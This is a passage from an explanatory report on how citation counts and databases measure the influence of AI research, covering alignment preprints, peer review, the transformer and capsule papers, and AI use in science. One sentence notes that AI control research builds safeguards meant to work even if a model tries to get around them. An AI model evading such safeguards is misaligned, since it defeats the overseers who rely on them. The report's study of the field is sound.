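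ETO sets the top-10% threshold using only safety articles, so the figures cannot show whether safety research is cited more than other AI research. They also do not adjust for differences in citation practices between safety topics, or for research missing from the database.

### Research that databases miss

In its early years, alignment research appeared largely outside journals and conferences. For *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) collected 707 preprints from arXiv, more than 1,300 items from blogs and personal websites, and 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers. Theoretical work tended to appear on the forum and applied work on arXiv.

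A database that includes preprints but not forum posts will favour applied work and miss the references in posts. An idea that many researchers adopted from a post could have no citations in the database.

The ratio of three posts to each preprint overstates how much was missing from arXiv, because Kirchner and colleagues' first search overlooked many recent preprints. They trained a classifier on the preprints they had already found and used it to find 4,621 more. The classifier made mistakes, but this second search shows that even specialists can badly underestimate the size of a young field.

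Under the narrower definition, safety research rose from 0.3 per cent of accepted papers at the ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026, not counting that year's NeurIPS. But some topics are still nearly absent. Only nine of the 2,328 safety papers were about AI control, which develops safeguards meant to work even if a model tries to get around them.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared generative AI research published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies and six American universities. With credit for each paper divided among its authors' institutions, company papers averaged 78 citations and university papers 22.

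OpenAlex, the database that Strauss and colleagues used, contained no papers from Anthropic, so they collected these from the company's website. Anthropic's papers had 8,127 citations, an average of 131 per paper, which an analyst using OpenAlex alone would have missed. The researchers' data still lacked about 13,000 citations to an OpenAI paper on training language models to follow instructions. Adding them would raise OpenAI's average from 278 to about 480.

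Research that companies keep secret can't receive citations. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that public output fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may be holding research back for competitive reasons. If a company publishes only its most impressive results, its average citations per paper could rise while other researchers learn less from the company.

Lists compiled by hand have gaps too. A commenter on the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a list of safety research, noticed that it included one 2019 paper by Dan Hendrycks but not another with four times as many citations. The missing paper would have easily topped the list for that year. The commenter thought the list favoured large organisations, since only the included paper had co-authors at DeepMind.

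Preprint servers cover recent AI research better than journals do, but they are growing so fast that raw counts from different years are hard to compare. Computer science accounts for much of the steep rise in arXiv submissions.

Some AI topics have grown even faster. ETO counted more than 130,000 English-language articles on large language models from 2019 to 2024, a period in which output grew by 886 per cent. Citation inflation is therefore a bigger problem for such topics than for science as a whole.

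### Do reviewers choose the papers that others cite?

Many AI researchers treat acceptance at a leading conference as a mark of quality, so it is useful to know whether reviewers' scores predict citations. In 2014, NeurIPS programme chairs Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence had two separate committees review about a tenth of the submissions. The committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, and each would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

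In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) checked the citations to the conference's submissions seven years later. They found 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, and most of those 680 had appeared elsewhere. The table shows the correlations between reviewers' judgements and the logarithm of each paper's citations.

| Papers | What reviewers judged | Correlation with citations |
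|---|---|---|
| 414 accepted | Quality | 0.05 |
| 414 accepted | Potential impact | 0.16 |
| 414 accepted | Confidence in their own review | 0.25 |
| 680 rejected | Quality | 0.22 |

Among accepted papers, the quality score had no significant relationship with later citations. The reviewers' confidence was a better predictor, perhaps because clearly written papers are easier to judge and to use. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the review process was good at identifying poor papers but not good ones.

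*Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) offers another explanation for the low correlation. The accepted papers all had fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores makes any relationship harder to see. If scores follow a bell curve, the conference accepted the highest-scoring papers, and citations rise at the same rate across the whole range of scores, then a correlation of 0.22 among the rejected papers would imply about 0.29 for all submissions and 0.15 for the accepted ones.

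The actual correlation for accepted papers was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05. The narrow range therefore probably explains much of the difference between accepted and rejected papers, and chance could explain the rest. But even 0.29 is a weak correlation, so the reviewers' scores were a poor guide to how often an individual paper would be cited.

More recent conferences give similar results. In *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research*, Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues (2025) compared scores and citations for accepted papers with at least one citation. The correlations ranged from 0.12 to 0.19 for ICLR between 2018 and 2023, and from 0.09 to 0.10 for NeurIPS between 2021 and 2023. Hoepner and colleagues point out that a topic's popularity affects citations regardless of a paper's quality. When they separated the 2023 ICLR papers by topic, the correlation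 became stronger in some topics and disappeared in others.

A low correlation doesn't show whether the reviewers' scores or the citations better indicated influence. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* tried to measure influence more directly, using 36,113 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025. It used a newer kind of disruption score, which compares a paper's position in the network of earlier work with its position in the network of later work. This score had almost no correlation with the reviewers' scores.

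That result is weaker evidence against reviewers than it appears. The main test of the new score was whether it could identify the 2 per cent of papers with the most citations from other ICLR submissions. Because the score was chosen for predicting citations, it is not independent evidence that a paper changed its field.

The study also labels some papers "topic initiators" and reports that their topics' share of ICLR papers grew 7.55 times as much as in a comparison group. But a paper gets this label only if its topic's share at least doubled afterwards, so strong growth is partly built into the definition. Every paper on that topic from that year also gets the label, including any that nobody used.

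### Capsule networks and the transformer

Two highly cited papers from the 2017 NeurIPS conference had very different effects on AI research. *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, by Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton, introduced a working capsule network. *Attention Is All You Need*, by Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, introduced the transformer.

Capsule networks were meant to improve on convolutional networks, then the standard design for recognising images. A convolutional network detects the parts of an object well but can lose information about how they fit together. A capsule is a group of artificial neurons that represents whether a part is present, along with properties such as its position and angle. Each capsule predicts what the whole object looks like, and the network sends that capsule's output to the higher-level capsule that best matches the prediction.

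The transformer was designed for translation. It lets each word in a sentence draw information from every other word, giving more weight to the relevant ones. Earlier translation networks mostly processed words one at a time, whereas a transformer can process all the words of a training text at once. This suits the chips that AI developers use and made it practical to train much larger models.

Both papers attracted citations quickly and led to many variants. The capsule paper has thousands of citations, easily enough for the top 1 per cent of its year, and the transformer paper ranked seventh in *Nature*'s 2025 list. An evaluator who checked only whether each paper was in the top 1 per cent would rate them equally. But the transformer paper's citations kept growing as language models spread, while capsule networks remained a specialised topic.

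Capsule networks worked well on small images of handwritten digits, but researchers struggled to apply them to larger problems. Paul Barham and Michael Isard argued in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019) that existing chips and software ran capsule networks inefficiently. In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (2023), Matthias Mitterreiter and colleagues found a deeper problem: many capsules stopped learning during training, and the networks did not build the hierarchy of parts and wholes that was supposed to be their main advantage.

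Recent evidence on use also shows that capsule networks did not replace convolutional networks, the design they were meant to improve. Hao, Xu and colleagues, whose study of AI in the natural sciences is discussed below, list the 15 AI methods that scientists use most. The list includes convolutional networks and large language models but not capsule networks. Capsule networks may still have modest use, which a list this short would miss.

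The transformer's adoption is much easier to document. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (July 2026) lists it among a few contributions that reshaped AI over the past decade. Strauss and colleagues used "transformer" as a search term to find papers on generative AI, and several studies in this section themselves used transformer-based models to sort papers.

The transformer's adoption doesn't show what would have happened without the paper. Translation systems already used attention, the transformer's main mechanism, and another team might have built something similar within a few years. But researchers did change the models they trained and the problems they attempted, and the change has lasted. The capsule paper mainly led to more research on capsules. That research was not necessarily wasted, since it showed where the idea failed, but the paper's influence was far narrower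 than its place in the top 1 per cent suggests.

### What happens when scientists use AI?

Scientists in other fields who use AI tend to receive more citations. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues) used a language model to identify 310,957 papers that used AI among 41.3 million in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. On average, the AI papers received 98.7 per cent more citations a year than the others.

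The difference between researchers was larger. Those who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received almost five times as many citations. Dividing the second ratio by the first suggests that they received only about 1.6 times as many citations per paper, so much of their citation advantage came from publishing more.

AI papers also covered a narrower range of topics. Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point, with papers on similar subjects close together, and found that groups of AI papers were spread out 4.63 per cent less than groups of other papers. The papers that built on the AI papers also engaged less with one another. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws researchers towards subjects that already have plenty of data.

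These comparisons do not show that AI caused the differences, because productive scientists may be more likely to adopt it. Scientists who used AI were still cited more when the team compared them with others who had similar early careers. But Hao and colleagues concede in the preprint version, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), that they could not fully establish a causal link.

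*When AI Meets Science* found a similar pattern across 46 fields. Papers using AI methods were concentrated in fewer topics and received more citations in their first three years. They were also more likely to be retracted, except in computer science and some other fields in the physical sciences and engineering. Retractions depend partly on how closely people check a paper, but the higher rate is a good reason not to treat the extra citations as proof of better work.

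Citing AI research is also associated with more citations. *Translating AI into scientific impact* (2026) compared papers' citations over five years with the share of their references that were to AI research. Citations increased with this share before levelling off, and the fitted curve peaks when slightly more than half of the references are to AI research. This may be because papers that combine AI with another subject have two audiences.

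AI can also help with the writing. *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?* (2026) scored papers from 0 to 1 for signs of AI-assisted writing. An increase of 0.1 was associated with 7.9 per cent more citations in the first year, after adjusting for the journal, discipline and authors' characteristics. The absolute difference was small, with matched papers in the PLoS journals averaging 0.98 citations if they had more signs of AI use and 0.82 if they had fewer. One year is too short to tell whether later researchers used the work.

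Other evidence shows that AI can widen the range of topics researchers study. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) found that basic research on proteins whose structures were unknown before AlphaFold increased by 15 to 40 per cent relative to basic research on proteins whose structures were already known. They found no similar shift in early drug development so far.

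This is better evidence of influence on a field's direction than a citation count, because Hill and Stein measured which proteins scientists studied and had a comparison group. It is also compatible with Hao and colleagues' result, because AI methods that need a lot of data may attract scientists to well-studied subjects, while a tool that supplies missing data can make neglected subjects easier to study.

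### How to compare two AI subfields

An analyst comparing AI safety with adversarial machine learning should first decide which papers belong to each. ETO's definition of safety includes research on adversarial attacks, so many papers could belong to both. The analyst can run the comparison once with the shared papers and once without them, using the same database and document types for both subfields. Making these choices before looking at the citations prevents the results from influencing which papers are included.

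The next step is to compare papers published in the same year. For each year, the analyst ranks all AI papers by citations, finds the threshold for the top 10 per cent, and calculates the share of each subfield's papers above it. Each subfield's median percentile for that year would show how its typical paper ranks. It is best to leave out papers less than two years old.

Combining the years too early can reverse the result, as in this invented example.

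| | Subfield A | Subfield B |
|---|---|---|
| Papers from 2021 | 100 | 500 |
| Share in AI's top 10%, 2021 | 20% | 18% |
| Papers from 2024 | 900 | 500 |
| Share in AI's top 10%, 2024 | 10% | 8% |
| Share in AI's top 10%, both years together | 11% | 13% |

Subfield A has the higher share in both years, but B has the higher share overall because more of its papers come from 2021, when both subfields' shares were higher.

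Each share also needs an interval. For 2024, the 95 per cent intervals are about 8 to 12 per cent for A and 6 to 10 per cent for B. The difference between them could be from about 1 percentage point in B's favour to 5 in A's. The figures for 2021 are even less certain because A had only 100 papers. The analyst should therefore not conclude that A does better. Any averages also need intervals, which the analyst can calculate by resampling.

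To check coverage, the analyst can draw 200 references at random from recent papers in each subfield, remove any that a language model invented, and see how many of the cited works are in the database. The sample should include forum posts and company reports if researchers in the subfield use them. If the database contains 180 of the works cited in one subfield but only 110 of those cited in the other, the comparison is unfair to the second. The analyst should then add the missing sources and recount the citations, or decline to rank the subfields.

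The final step is to look for evidence of adoption. The analyst could choose 30 papers at random from each subfield's share of the top 10 per cent, and have two people read 20 later papers that cite each one. Without seeing the citation counts, the readers would record whether the later papers used the cited paper's method, data or result, or only mentioned it. They should also look for uses that leave no citation, such as in software packages, safety tests and developers' technical reports. For each adopted paper, they would then check what researchers had used before, whether other teams were about to publish something similar, and whether the change lasted. The capsule paper would have many citations but show little adoption beyond its own topic.
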